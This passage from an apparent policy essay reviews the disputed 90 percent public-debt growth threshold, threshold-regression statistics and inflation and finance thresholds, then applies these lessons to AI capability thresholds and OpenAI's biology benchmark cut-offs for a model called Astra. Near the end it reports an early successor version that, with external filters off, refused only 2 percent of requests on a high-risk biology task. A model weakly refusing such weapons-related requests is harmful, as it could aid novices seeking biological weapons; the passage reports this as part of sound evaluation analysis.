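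A spreadsheet formula also averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's omission affected the top bin, because Austria and Denmark never had debt that high and the relevant Australian and Canadian years were already missing. Belgium had spent 25 years above 90 percent, more than any other country, and had grown by 2.6 percent a year. Together with the years already missing, its omission left 71 of the 110 country-years that belonged in the top bin.

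Reinhart and Rogoff also averaged growth within each country first, so every country in a debt bin counted equally, however many years it had spent there. The United Kingdom spent 19 years above 90 percent, from 1946 to 1964, and grew by 2.4 percent a year. New Zealand, with its earlier years missing, contributed only 1951, when output fell by 7.6 percent. If these were the only two countries in the bin, averaging by country would give (−7.6 + 2.4) / 2 = −2.6 percent, while counting each of the 20 years once would give (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) / 20 = 1.9 percent.

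Averaging the seven remaining countries reproduces the published figure of −0.1 percent. Average growth in the top bin was 2.9 percent in Greece, 2.4 in Ireland, 2.4 in the United Kingdom, 1.0 in Italy, 0.7 in Japan, −2.0 in the United States and −7.9 in New Zealand (miscopied from −7.6). Without New Zealand, the average is 1.2 percent. The apparent collapse of growth at high debt therefore depended on one year in one small country. A dock strike that year lasted almost six months and became a national emergency, and it is hard to see how public debt contributed to the contraction.

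Herndon and colleagues recalculated mean growth above 90 percent with each problem alone and in combination:

| Problems included in the calculation | Mean growth above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (all data, each country-year counted once) | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet range only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet range and missing years | 1.7% |
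| Spreadsheet range and equal weight | 1.4% |
| Missing years and equal weight | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

The famous spreadsheet error accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points, whether it is corrected first or last. Most of the discrepancy came from the missing years and the weighting together. The omissions left New Zealand with a single very bad year, and the weighting gave that year as much influence as 19 British years.

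The other three bins hardly changed:

| Public debt, share of GDP | Mean, original | Mean, corrected | Median, original | Median, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

In the corrected means, growth is 1.0 percentage point lower above 90 percent than in the bin below, compared with 2.9 points in the original. The largest drop is now between the two lowest bins, where debt levels were not a concern in the austerity debate.

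### Is it wrong to count countries equally?

Herndon and colleagues called the weighting inappropriate, which is too strong. Reinhart and Rogoff, in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, explained that they did not want Greece, with its 19 years of high debt, to dominate the result. The econometrician James Hamilton sided with them in Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff data problems*, explaining that the choice of weighting depends on what one assumes about countries' growth rates. If all countries would grow at the same expected rate given the same debt, every country-year is another observation of that rate and should count equally. If each country has its own growth rate at high debt and the aim is to find the typical one, averaging by country makes sense. Hamilton added in Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff and Herndon-Ash-Pollin* that a fuller statistical model would give an answer between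 the two.

Nineteen consecutive years in one country are also not 19 independent pieces of evidence, because good years tend to follow good years, as Herndon and colleagues concede. But as EPI's *A slight bit of substance* points out, this doesn't mean 19 years should count no more than one. If high debt harms an economy slowly, as Reinhart and Rogoff suggest, a long spell should be more informative than a single year just over the threshold.

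With the full data, the choice of weighting hardly matters. Average growth above the 90 percent threshold is 1.9 percent if countries count equally and 2.2 percent if country-years do. Counting countries equally was defensible in general, but it badly distorted the average in a bin where one of seven countries had a single observation.

*Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) shows how much the corrected average still depended on New Zealand. Mean growth at debt above 90 percent of GDP rises to 0.3 percent once the formula covers every country. Adding New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949 raises it to 1.0 percent with one historical series for the country's GDP and 2.0 percent with another. The two series differ in whether they place a boom and bust in 1950 and 1951 or a year later. That difference in dating should not move a finding about 20 economies over six decades by a full percentage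 point.

### What the bins could not show

Even with perfect data and uncontroversial weights, the method could not have located a threshold at 90 percent, because Reinhart and Rogoff chose that cut-off before they looked at growth. In *Debt and Growth Revisited* (2010), they said the bins reflected "our interpretation of much of the literature and policy discussion" about what counts as high debt. They acknowledged that drawing such lines takes "arbitrary judgments" and that other cut-offs deserved study. They did not go higher because that would have left them with a few case studies. Only about 8 percent of postwar observations were above 90 percent of GDP, and about 2 percent were at or above 120 percent.

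Comparing bin averages can suggest a threshold where none exists. Suppose that growth is 4 percent in a country with no debt and falls steadily by 0.2 percentage points for every 10 points of debt. If observations are spread evenly within each bin, and those in the top bin run from 90 to 190 percent, average growth in the four bins is 3.7, 3.1, 2.5 and 1.2 percent. The last drop is more than twice as large as either of the others, which looks like a threshold at 90 percent, but it is larger only because the top bin is wider.

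A real break at another debt level would also show up as a drop in average growth at 90 percent. Suppose growth were 3 percent at any debt up to 120 percent of GDP and 1 percent beyond that. If half the observations in the top bin were beyond 120 percent, the bin would average 2 percent. Growth would then appear to fall from 3 to 2 percent at 90 percent of GDP, although the real break is at 120 percent.

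Fixed bin edges cause a further problem when the variable used to sort the data depends on the outcome. GDP is the denominator of the debt ratio, so a boom lowers the ratio and a slump raises it. New Zealand's ratio dipped just below 90 percent in the boom of 1950 and rose back above it in the slump of 1951, although the government owed about the same in both years. The boom year was therefore counted in the 60 to 90 percent bin and the slump year in the top bin.

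Herndon and colleagues tested the 90 percent threshold by splitting the top bin at 120 percent. In the postwar data, mean growth was 3.2 percent with debt of 60 to 90 percent of GDP, 2.4 percent with debt of 90 to 120 percent, and 1.6 percent above that. In the data starting in 1790, it was 2.5 percent in the bins on either side of 90 percent and 1.6 percent above 120. Growth is lower at very high debt, but neither dataset shows a sharp drop at 90 percent. Because 120 is as arbitrary a cutoff as 90 and few observations lie above it, they also fitted a smooth curve to all the postwar country-years, without bins. Growth fell from almost 5 percent at zero debt to a little over 3 percent at debt of 30 percent of GDP. Between 38 and 117 percent, the data were compatible with steady growth of 3 percent.

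That early bend isn't a dependable threshold either. In data from 1980 onwards, mean growth was 2.5, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.0 percent across the original four bins, so the drop at low debt disappears. From 2000 to 2009, countries above 90 percent grew faster (1.7 percent) than those between 60 and 90 (1.3 percent), but only four countries were in the top bin and the difference could easily be chance.

### The authors' defence

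Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error almost at once but denied selecting data to suit their conclusion. They said the New Zealand figures were new to their dataset and not yet checked. Their treatment of Spain supports their denial. They left out Spanish growth from 1959 to 1980 because their sources conflicted, but Spain had low debt and growth of about 6 percent in those years, so including them would have raised average growth at low debt and strengthened the original finding. They have not explained why they included the American figures for the late 1940s but left out the Canadian and Australian ones.

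Their best point, made in Rogoff's (2013) *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, is that the 2010 paper gave four estimates of growth when debt is above 90 percent of GDP, and the critics first attacked only the one that was badly wrong. The other three were the postwar median of 1.6 percent and, for the period since 1790, a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1.9. All are much closer to the critics' 2.2 percent than to the faulty estimate of −0.1. The complaint is fair, and Herndon, Ash and Pollin covered the medians and the long sample in their journal version. But the same errors had affected those estimates too, and none of them shows growth collapsing.

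Rogoff also said that the 2010 paper claimed only that high debt and low growth went together, not that one caused the other. The paper's wording is not always consistent with this, since at one point it refers to the "nonlinear effect of debt on growth". In *Debt and Growth Revisited*, Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that at high levels of debt the influence runs both ways, with slow growth also raising debt. A government deciding whether to cut spending needs to know how strong each effect is, and it can't learn that from average growth rates by debt bin.

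Reinhart and Rogoff had qualified their claim about the threshold long before the critique. In August 2010 they wrote that they did not expect growth to be normal at 89 percent and poor at 91, any more than a car crash is unlikely at 54 miles an hour and nearly certain at 56. They compared the 90 percent line to a 55 mile an hour speed limit. The comparison is a good one, but accepting it means dropping the claim that growth falls abruptly at 90 percent. Crash risk rises smoothly with speed, so a speed limit is a convention, and choosing 55 over 65 has to be justified by weighing the harm from crashes against the time lost to slower journeys.

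Reinhart and Rogoff also did not accept responsibility for austerity. *Debt and growth* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013) collected statements in which they had argued for stimulus, debt write-downs and patience. Reinhart had told a Senate committee in February 2010 that withdrawing support quickly could tip the economy back into recession. Politicians who used the 90 percent figure to demand immediate cuts went beyond what Reinhart and Rogoff had said in the original paper.

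The most substantial answer to the critique was published before it. Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff (2012), in *Debt Overhangs*, looked at whole episodes instead of single years. They found 26 cases since the early 1800s in which an advanced economy's debt stayed above 90 percent of GDP for at least five years. The average episode lasted 23 years. Growth averaged 2.3 percent a year during these episodes and 3.5 percent in other periods. In 23 of the 26, growth was lower than the same country's average at lower debt. Over 23 years, an economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year reaches 221 percent of its starting size, while one that grows by 2.3 percent reaches 169 percent, almost a quarter less.

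This is a better study. It counts New Zealand's 1951 as the last year of an episode that began in 1881, and its episodes are long enough that ordinary recessions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But a country's years of high and low debt may still fall in different centuries, with different technology and wars. Reinhart and colleagues also defined an episode using the 90 percent line from the 2010 paper, so their results cannot show whether 70 or 110 percent would have done as well.

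### Pollin's answer and what remained

In January 2014 Pollin agreed that the spreadsheet error would not have been worth discussing on its own, since none of the three problems had a large effect without the others. He objected that the finding failed when someone made a different reasonable choice. He said Reinhart and Rogoff still hadn't explained why one year in New Zealand should count as much as 19 years in Britain. He also noted that their erratum put median growth at 2.9 percent in the 60 to 90 percent debt bin and 2.5 percent above it, a gap of 0.4 percentage points instead of the full point they continued to cite.

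That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Pollin's preferred figure should also meet his demand for robustness. The erratum gives a gap of 0.4 points with one New Zealand series but a full point with the other, and the gap is 0.6 points using Herndon and colleagues' own corrected medians.

By then the two sides disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggested. Pollin accepted that growth "may be somewhat slower" above 90 percent, but denied that anyone could count on this in most circumstances. Rogoff accepted that growth does not change suddenly at that level. The data still showed a modest negative association between debt and growth. Average growth was lower above 90 percent by about one percentage point in the corrected postwar means and 0.4 points in the means since 1790. The association was weaker in recent decades and had no visible break at 90 percent.

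If growth collapsed when debt reached 90 percent of GDP, a government at 88 percent would have good reason to cut spending immediately, even in a recession, while a government at 60 percent would have no urgent need to cut. If growth declines gradually or hardly at all, ten more points of debt do about as much harm at 60 percent as at 88. The government at 88 percent then has to compare that harm with the damage from cutting now, and being close to 90 percent doesn't affect the comparison.

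The first fault to look for in any other threshold is arbitrary bins. Researchers can check for this by moving the bin edges and seeing whether the effect moves with them. Suppose an AI developer finds that models scoring above 70 on a biology test help novices more than models scoring below 70. If help rises steadily with the score, the developer would also have found a difference at 60 or 80, so the comparison is no evidence for a threshold at 70.

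It is just as easy to check whether a result depends heavily on how the data are weighted. A researcher can recalculate the result under each defensible weighting, then leave out one contributor at a time. Leaving out New Zealand changes the published average by 1.3 points, while leaving out any of the other six countries changes it by at most half a point. This calculation takes a few minutes and would have revealed the problem in 2010.

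The third fault was that outsiders could not see the working data, so they could not check the averages. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical series, which was more than the journal required, but not the choice of years or the calculations that turned the series into four averages. Even after the critique, Reinhart asked Herndon, Ash and Pollin not to share the working spreadsheet. Economists at EPI had doubted the 90 percent line since 2010, because theory gave no reason for it and slow growth could cause high debt. For three years they could argue that the threshold was implausible, but they could not find out that the calculations left out Belgium. AI developers often disclose less about the tests behind their thresholds than Reinhart and Rogoff did about their averages.

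## Estimating a threshold from data: debt, inflation and finance

Reinhart and Rogoff fixed their 90 percent line in advance, but threshold regression estimates the line from the data. The researcher assumes that one relation holds below some unknown point and another above it, then tries every candidate point and keeps the one that fits best. Economists have used this method and its close relatives to look for thresholds in debt, inflation and the size of the financial sector.

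### One relation below the point, another above it

In the simplest version, growth has one average below the threshold and a different average above it:

y = a₁ + e if x ≤ τ, and y = a₂ + e if x > τ.

Here y is a country's growth in a given year, x is its debt as a percentage of GDP, τ is the unknown threshold, and e is everything else that affects growth that year. The jump in growth at τ is a₂ − a₁. Most studies also let growth vary with debt on each side of τ, so the slope can change there as well as the level.

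If only the slope changes, the relation has a kink:

y = a + b₁ × min(x − τ, 0) + b₂ × max(x − τ, 0) + e.

Each extra point of debt changes growth by b₁ below τ and by b₂ above it. The two lines meet at τ, so growth has a kink there rather than a jump. A government that has just crossed a kink has lost almost no growth yet and needs only to avoid going much further, whereas after a jump it would already have lost the growth.

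Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, fitted a kink to the American part of Reinhart and Rogoff's data, which covers the 218 years from 1792 to 2009. The equation related each year's growth to the previous year's debt and growth. Hansen tried every threshold from 10 to 70 percent of GDP in steps of 0.1, and for each one found the slopes that gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The smallest sum overall came at 43.8 percent. Below that threshold, growth rose by 0.033 percentage points for each extra point of debt, and above it growth fell by 0.067. On those figures, going from 44 to 90 percent would cut the next year's growth by about three percentage points, a very large effect if it is real.

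### Testing whether there is a threshold at all

One of the 601 candidate thresholds has to fit best even if no threshold exists, so finding the best fit is not evidence of one. The researcher has to show that the kink fits better than a straight line by more than chance would explain. Hansen's kink reduced the variance of the errors only from 17.6 to 17.2. The usual test statistic, the proportional reduction multiplied by the number of observations, was 5.66.

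A statistic of 5.66 would have had a p-value of about 0.02 if Hansen had picked 43.8 percent in advance, but that calculation doesn't apply because he searched for the threshold. If there is no threshold, b₁ equals b₂ and the equation describes the same straight line whatever τ is. The data then contain no information about τ, and the search picks whichever candidate best fits the noise.

Hansen solved this with a bootstrap, building artificial data to see what chance alone can produce. He took the errors left over by the straight line and multiplied each by a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, which gave an artificial growth series with no kink by construction. He then ran the whole search on this series, recorded the statistic, and repeated the process 10,000 times. About 15 percent of the artificial series matched or exceeded 5.66, so the p-value was 0.15. The cutoff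 for the top tenth was 7.1, compared with 2.7 in the ordinary test of a single threshold fixed in advance. It is higher because the search tries the same 601 thresholds on every artificial series, and because the method allows for growth having been more erratic in some periods than in others.

Hansen was right to call the result inconclusive, because the test could easily have missed a real kink. In simulations based on the American data, it detected a slope change about as large as the estimated one roughly 70 percent of the time, but a change of 0.04 only 24 percent of the time. The 90 percent confidence interval for the threshold ran from 30.8 to 70.0 percent of GDP. Since 70 was the highest value Hansen tried, the true upper end may be higher. American debt was at or above 80 percent of GDP in only seven of the 218 years.

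Hansen assumed a kink and knew of no way to test that assumption. Hidalgo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a test in *Minimax Risk in Estimating Kink Threshold and Testing Continuity* and applied it to the same American data. They rejected the kink (p = 0.029). When they allowed a jump, the best-fitting threshold moved from 43.8 to 17.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10.5 to 39 percent, which excludes Hansen's estimate.

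The new threshold is also hard to believe. If growth was 3.5 percent last year, the fitted equations predict growth of 2.7 percent with debt just below the threshold and 4.2 percent with debt just above it, so growth jumps upwards as debt increases. The biggest change at 17.2 percent is in how much of one year's growth carries over into the next, which rises from almost none to about half. That could well reflect a difference between historical eras and have little to do with debt. In Swedish data for 1881 to 2009, Hidalgo and colleagues put the jump at 21.3 percent, with a confidence interval that starts at 15.3 percent and has no upper limit.

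More data would make estimates of a threshold's location more precise, but only slowly. The rates that Hidalgo and colleagues set out imply that making the typical error ten times smaller takes about ten times as much data if the relation has a jump, and 100 times as much if it has a kink and the researcher knows this. A researcher who doesn't know which it has may need 1,000 times as much, and Hidalgo and colleagues proved that no estimator can avoid this in the worst case.

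### The best step through a straight line

The bootstrap guards against mistaking noise for a threshold, but it doesn't guard against mistaking a slope for a threshold if the researcher compares the step only with a flat line.

A step can explain most of the variance in a straight-line relation that has no threshold. Suppose y = 1 − x, with x spread evenly from 0 to 1 and no noise. If the step is at t, the average of y is 1 − t/2 to the left of t and (1 − t)/2 to the right. The difference is 0.5 wherever t is. The step accounts for a variance of t(1 − t) × 0.5², and the total variance of y is 1/12, so the share explained is 3t(1 − t). This is largest at t = 0.5, where it equals 75 percent.

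A researcher who fitted a step to these data would therefore report a threshold at 0.5, a drop of 0.5 and an excellent fit. A test would also correctly and overwhelmingly reject the hypothesis of no relation. But the relation does not change at 0.5, and the estimated threshold falls there only because 0.5 is the middle of the data. If the sample stopped at x = 0.6, the best step would be at 0.3 and would still explain 75 percent of the variance. An estimated threshold that moves when the range of the sample changes may be an artifact of that range.

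The remedy is to make the step compete with smooth alternatives, either on data held back from the fitting or with a penalty for each extra number estimated. The obvious competitor is a straight line, which here explains everything and needs one number fewer than the step. A spline, made of short curves joined smoothly, can follow a relation that bends. A smooth transition model spreads the change over a range:

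y = a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) / (1 + exp(−k(x − τ))) + e.

The data determine both the threshold τ and the steepness k. If k is very large, the change is almost a jump. If k is small, the change is so gradual that it looks like a straight line over the observed range. A claimed break is credible if it fits the data better than all of these alternatives.

Even the right comparison can need more data than exist. Suppose growth falls steadily by two percentage points between the lowest and highest debt levels, with as much unexplained variation from year to year as in Hansen's American series. A researcher who fitted a step and then added a slope would need at least 800 yearly observations before the slope was likely to be statistically significant by the usual standard of two standard errors from zero. No single country has records that long. Pooling 40 countries provides enough observations only if the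 countries are alike and their years are independent of one another.

### Debt thresholds from 77 percent to none

Three papers reported a debt threshold: *Finding the Tipping Point* (Caner, Grennes and Koehler-Geib, 2010), *The real effects of debt* (Cecchetti, Mohanty and Zampolli, 2011) and *The impact of high government debt on economic growth and its channels* (Checherita-Westphal and Rother, 2012). Three later papers found the threshold unstable, absent or confined to some countries: *The 90% Public Debt Threshold* (Égert, 2013), a paper by Pescatori, Sandri and Simon (2014), and *Is there a Debt-Threshold Effect on Output Growth?* (Chudik, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2015).

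| Study | Data | Method | Threshold (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caner and colleagues | 79 countries, averages for 1980–2008 | Threshold regression with one observation per country | 77% |
| Cecchetti and colleagues | 18 rich countries, 1980–2010 | Threshold regression | About 85% |
| Checherita-Westphal and Rother | 12 euro area countries, about 40 years from 1970 | Curve with a turning point | 90–100%, with harm possible from 70–80% |
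| Égert | Reinhart and Rogoff's data | Threshold regression | None at 90%, possibly one near 20% |
| Pescatori and colleagues | IMF historical debt data | Growth in the 1, 5, 10 and 15 years after debt crossed various lines | None |
| Chudik and colleagues | 40 countries, 1965–2010 | Threshold regression allowing for national differences and shared shocks | None in general; 50–60% where debt is rising |

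The estimates of 77, 85 and 90 to 100 percent come from overlapping samples, so they are not three independent confirmations of the original claim. Belgium, Greece and Italy, all with high debt and mostly slow growth, are in all three samples. Rogoff defended the claim by citing the European study and the 85 percent estimate from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks.

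The 77 percent estimate is also fragile. Only 12 of the 79 countries were above the line, and Caner and colleagues estimated five numbers from those 12. The test for a threshold had a p-value of 0.093. When they left out each country's initial income, which let them use 99 countries, the estimated threshold rose to 97.6 percent. In developing countries alone it was 64 percent. Yet they gave the 77 percent figure a 95 percent confidence interval with no width, from 77.06 to 77.06. Such an interval accounts for chance on the assumption that the equation is right, but changing the equation and sample moved the estimate by 20 points.

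Caner and colleagues also tested Reinhart and Rogoff's method by trying a second cutoff. They found different relations on either side both when they split the data at 90 percent and when they split it at 60 percent. They concluded that this approach cannot identify a clear threshold.

Égert used a formal search to estimate the debt threshold in Reinhart and Rogoff's own data and concluded that the 90 percent threshold was "not in the Reinhart-Rogoff data". He found a possible tipping point near 20 percent but warned readers to take it "with a pinch of salt". That figure is close to the 17.2 percent that Hidalgo and colleagues found for the United States, but both come from the same historical collection, so they are hardly independent. A 20 percent debt limit would also be a strange policy. The median debt ratio in the postwar data was 36 percent, so most rich countries would have been over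 the limit most of the time.

Chudik and colleagues raised a problem that affects nearly all the pooled studies. When oil prices spike or a financial crisis spreads, growth falls and debt rises in dozens of countries at once. A method that treats these as dozens of separate observations greatly overstates the precision of its estimates and can detect thresholds that aren't there. Once Chudik and colleagues allowed for such shared shocks, they found no threshold that applied to all countries, nor a simple one within the 19 advanced or the 21 developing economies. They did find slower growth where debt was above 50 to 60 percent of GDP and still rising. They also found that a persistent build-up of debt slows long-run growth whatever level it starts from, which fits a smooth relation without a threshold.

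Thresholds may also differ between countries. Rogoff says that an early version of the 2010 paper called for work on country-specific thresholds. This is sensible, but Chudik and colleagues point out that estimating them would require much longer records than almost any country has. Eberhardt and Presbitero (2015), in *Public debt and growth*, found some evidence that countries with more debt grow more slowly in the long run, but no common threshold within countries. Bentour, in *On the public debt and growth threshold*, fitted Hansen's kink model to 20 advanced economies from 1880 to 2010 and found that the relation was unstable over time in every country.

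Economists have kept looking for thresholds anyway, and in 2025 were still estimating new ones with smooth transition models. Published thresholds for European countries range from about 54 percent for newer EU members to 90 or 100 percent for the euro area.

### Slow growth also raises debt

None of this shows whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. Under the arithmetic that links the two Maastricht limits, if two countries run the same deficit, the one that grows more slowly ends up with a higher debt ratio. If five countries all run deficits of 3 percent of GDP, and their economies grow by 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 percent a year for reasons unrelated to debt, their debt ratios end up at 50, 60, 75, 100 and 150 percent.

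A researcher who put a step at 90 percent would find average growth of 5 percent below it and 2.5 percent above. The step would explain 75 percent of the variation, and a step at any other level would explain no more. But debt has no effect on growth in these five countries, so paying it off would not make them grow faster. More data of the same kind, or a better test for breaks, would only make the false threshold look more certain.

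Researchers have tried to address this problem in several ways. Hansen used the previous year's debt, which removes the immediate effect of a recession on the debt ratio but not the effect of decades of slow growth. Pescatori and colleagues looked at growth up to 15 years ahead for a similar reason. Caner and colleagues added each country's debt in 1980 to their equation and got the same thresholds, but whatever slowed a country's growth before 1980 may have kept slowing it afterwards.

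Nicaragua, their most extreme case, shows the difficulty. They calculated that it would have grown 4.7 percentage points faster each year if its debt had been at their 64 percent threshold for developing countries. At their estimate of 0.02 points of growth lost per point of debt, that implies average debt of almost 300 percent of GDP. Nicaragua fought a civil war for much of the 1980s, which would have ruined both its growth and its public finances.

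Panizza and Presbitero (2014), in *Public debt and economic growth*, looked for changes in debt that slow growth could not have caused. They used exchange rate movements, which change the value of a government's foreign-currency debt in its own currency, to isolate the effect of debt on growth in a group of rich countries. Debt and growth were negatively correlated in their data, but the correlation disappeared with this method. The method assumes that exchange rate movements affect growth only through debt, which is debatable because they also affect exports. Even so, it provides better evidence on causation than any of the threshold estimates.

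The same doubt applies to the most popular alternative to a threshold, the idea that the direction of debt matters at least as much as its level. Pescatori and colleagues drew this conclusion after finding that countries with high but falling debt grow as fast as countries with low debt, and Chudik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They may be right, but growth is one of the main reasons a debt ratio falls, and countries that are growing well tend to keep growing well for a while. Chudik and colleagues' version is more convincing because they explicitly modelled the effect of growth on debt.

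### Which estimates reach print

Heimberger (2023), in *Do higher public debt levels reduce economic growth?*, pooled 816 estimates from 47 studies. On average, a ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio of public debt to GDP was associated with growth 0.14 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.19), a modest but apparently well-established effect.

Chance should scatter estimates on both sides of the true effect, most widely in small studies. Heimberger found fewer estimates near or above zero than the spread of the other estimates would predict. The likely explanation is publication bias, in which journals prefer studies that find harm and authors leave other results unpublished. After correcting for this bias, Heimberger could no longer reject an effect of zero. Studies that addressed reverse causation also tended to find less harm.

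The correction has weaknesses. It infers missing studies from the distribution of published results, and failing to reject a zero effect does not show that the effect is zero. The result on thresholds is clearer. Heimberger found no universal threshold, and the published estimates varied with the choice of data and method. Publication bias could affect thresholds even more than slopes, because a specific tipping point is a more notable finding than a gentle curve.

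### Inflation thresholds differ by type of country

Economists have looked for a similar threshold in inflation, where the case for one is stronger because hyperinflation is clearly ruinous. *Threshold Effects in the Relationship Between Inflation and Growth* (Khan and Senhadji, 2001) used data on 140 countries from 1960 to 1998 and put the threshold at 1 to 3 percent a year in industrial countries and 11 to 12 percent in developing ones.

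Bruno and Easterly (1998), in *Inflation crises and long-run growth*, defined an inflation crisis as inflation above 40 percent. In countries that had gone through a crisis, growth fell sharply while inflation was above that level and recovered strongly once it came down. In countries that had never had one, they found no consistent relation between inflation and growth. Like Reinhart and Rogoff, they chose the cut-off themselves, so the study shows that very high inflation is damaging but not that the damage begins at 40 percent. The recovery is useful evidence that inflation itself held growth back, because a poor or badly governed country would usually remain so after inflation fell, and its growth would not be expected to recover.

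Thresholds of 2, 11 and 40 percent can't all be the inflation rate at which growth starts to suffer everywhere, but each may be roughly right for the countries and question its study covered. Where prices have risen quickly for decades, wages and contracts often rise with them automatically, so 10 percent inflation does less damage there than it would in Switzerland. A central bank that adopted the worldwide figure without checking which countries it came from could be badly wrong. A capability threshold has the same problem if the amount of help that greatly improves a novice's chances makes no difference to a trained chemist.

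### "Too much finance" and the placebo test

Poor countries with few banks tend to grow faster as lending expands. But *Too Much Finance?* (Arcand, Berkes and Panizza, 2015) estimated that finance starts to reduce growth when credit to households and businesses reaches about 100 percent of GDP, a claim that was easy to believe after the 2008 financial crisis.

Much of the evidence came from fitting a quadratic equation, which includes both the amount of credit and its square. If the coefficient on the square is negative, the fitted curve rises and then falls, and researchers take the peak as the turning point. Checherita-Westphal and Rother found their debt threshold the same way.

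Cline (2015), in *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion?*, tested the method on three variables that should have no harmful level: doctors, research technicians and fixed telephone lines, each relative to population. All three appeared to help growth up to a point and harm it beyond that. Cline argues that rich countries grow more slowly because they have already caught up with the best available technology, and that they also have more of almost everything. The squared term therefore picks up part of the slowdown and makes whichever variable the researcher has put in the equation look harmful at high levels.

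A fitted quadratic can also show a turning point where the true relationship has none. The logarithm of x always rises, but more and more slowly. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 0.8 and explains 89 percent of the variance. If x were credit and the sample ran from 0 to 200 percent of GDP, the peak would be at 160 percent, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that finance becomes harmful beyond that level.

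Arcand, Berkes and Panizza replied that Cline's algebraic proof had a problem. They also showed that their result survived when they let the effect of initial income be nonlinear, which should have absorbed the slowdown Cline described. When they allowed for lasting, unmeasured differences between countries, the turning point for finance held up, but those for doctors and research technicians did not. This is a good answer to the placebo test because it gives a reason to treat finance differently from doctors.

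Cline replied in *Further Statistical Debate On 'Too Much Finance'* that the critics had also fitted a logarithmic curve, in which more finance always raises growth, but by diminishing amounts, and that this curve explained growth about as well as the quadratic. If so, the data cannot show whether finance beyond some level reduces growth or just adds less to it, which a regulator would want to know before capping credit.

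The placebo test takes little effort and would suit AI well. Models tend to improve at many things together, so a developer that found a break in some measure of danger at a certain biology score could check for a similar break when the same measure is plotted against history or law scores. If one appeared there too, the original break would not be good evidence that the biology score in particular marks the threshold.

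### Outcomes on both sides of the line

Reinhart and Rogoff had data on over a thousand postwar country-years, and Chudik and colleagues had up to 1,840, from 40 countries over 46 years. Both datasets include measured growth for every country-year, on either side of any proposed threshold. Even with this much data, economists still disagree about whether debt has a threshold, where it is, and whether debt slows growth at all.

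AI developers have almost no data on outcomes above their thresholds, and a policy that works prevents them from collecting the data that would test it. The developer adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold, so nobody sees what the same model would have done without them. If a year then passes without serious harm, it could be because the safeguards worked or because there was little danger to begin with.

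In any case, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety unless it is very long. Suppose that 20 models above a threshold each spent a year in public use without extra safeguards, and no catastrophe followed. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the yearly probability of catastrophe per model could still be as high as 14 percent. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent, the point at which the hypothetical safeguard described earlier became worth its cost, would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Developers therefore have to measure something far more frequent than catastrophes, and they mostly measure how well their models score on tests.

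## Benchmark scores and the cut-offs set on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers like benchmarks because they can run the same one on every new model. To use a benchmark as evidence about a capability threshold, a developer has to pick an indicative cut-off, a score that represents wording such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards released with Astra in September, gives a detailed example in its biology section. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks but only High for biological and chemical weapons.

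### From "meaningful assistance" to four scores

OpenAI suspects that a main obstacle for novices trying to make a known biological weapon is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge gained by doing the work. It therefore runs four tests of whether a model can answer questions about that work.

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra, raw score | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
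|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, some with images | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in well-known published procedures | 108 | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60, multiple choice | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

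OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer in the raw score. On raw scores, Astra is above two of the four cut-offs. OpenAI then counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on what Astra could have done without its safety training. This puts Astra above a third cut-off, the one for tacit knowledge. The percentages for that test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Astra needed 48 correct answers, so it would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly.

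SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, also tests models before their release, and it leaves out refused questions when it calculates scores. This assumes a model would do as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered. Astra then scores 38 out of 44 on tacit knowledge, or 86 percent, and the other three results stay on the same side of their cut-offs. So the count of three is the same whichever correction OpenAI uses.

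Raw benchmark scores can change a lot between versions of a model for reasons unrelated to biological ability, such as how often the model refuses requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of Astra's successor that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, refused only 2 percent of requests on one high-risk task, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

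OpenAI concludes from three scores above their cut-offs that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution. This is a weaker claim than a finding that Astra gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. It now says that laboratory trials with people may change its conclusion about Astra. Treating a model as High as a precaution is a reasonable default because acting late is usually worse than acting early.

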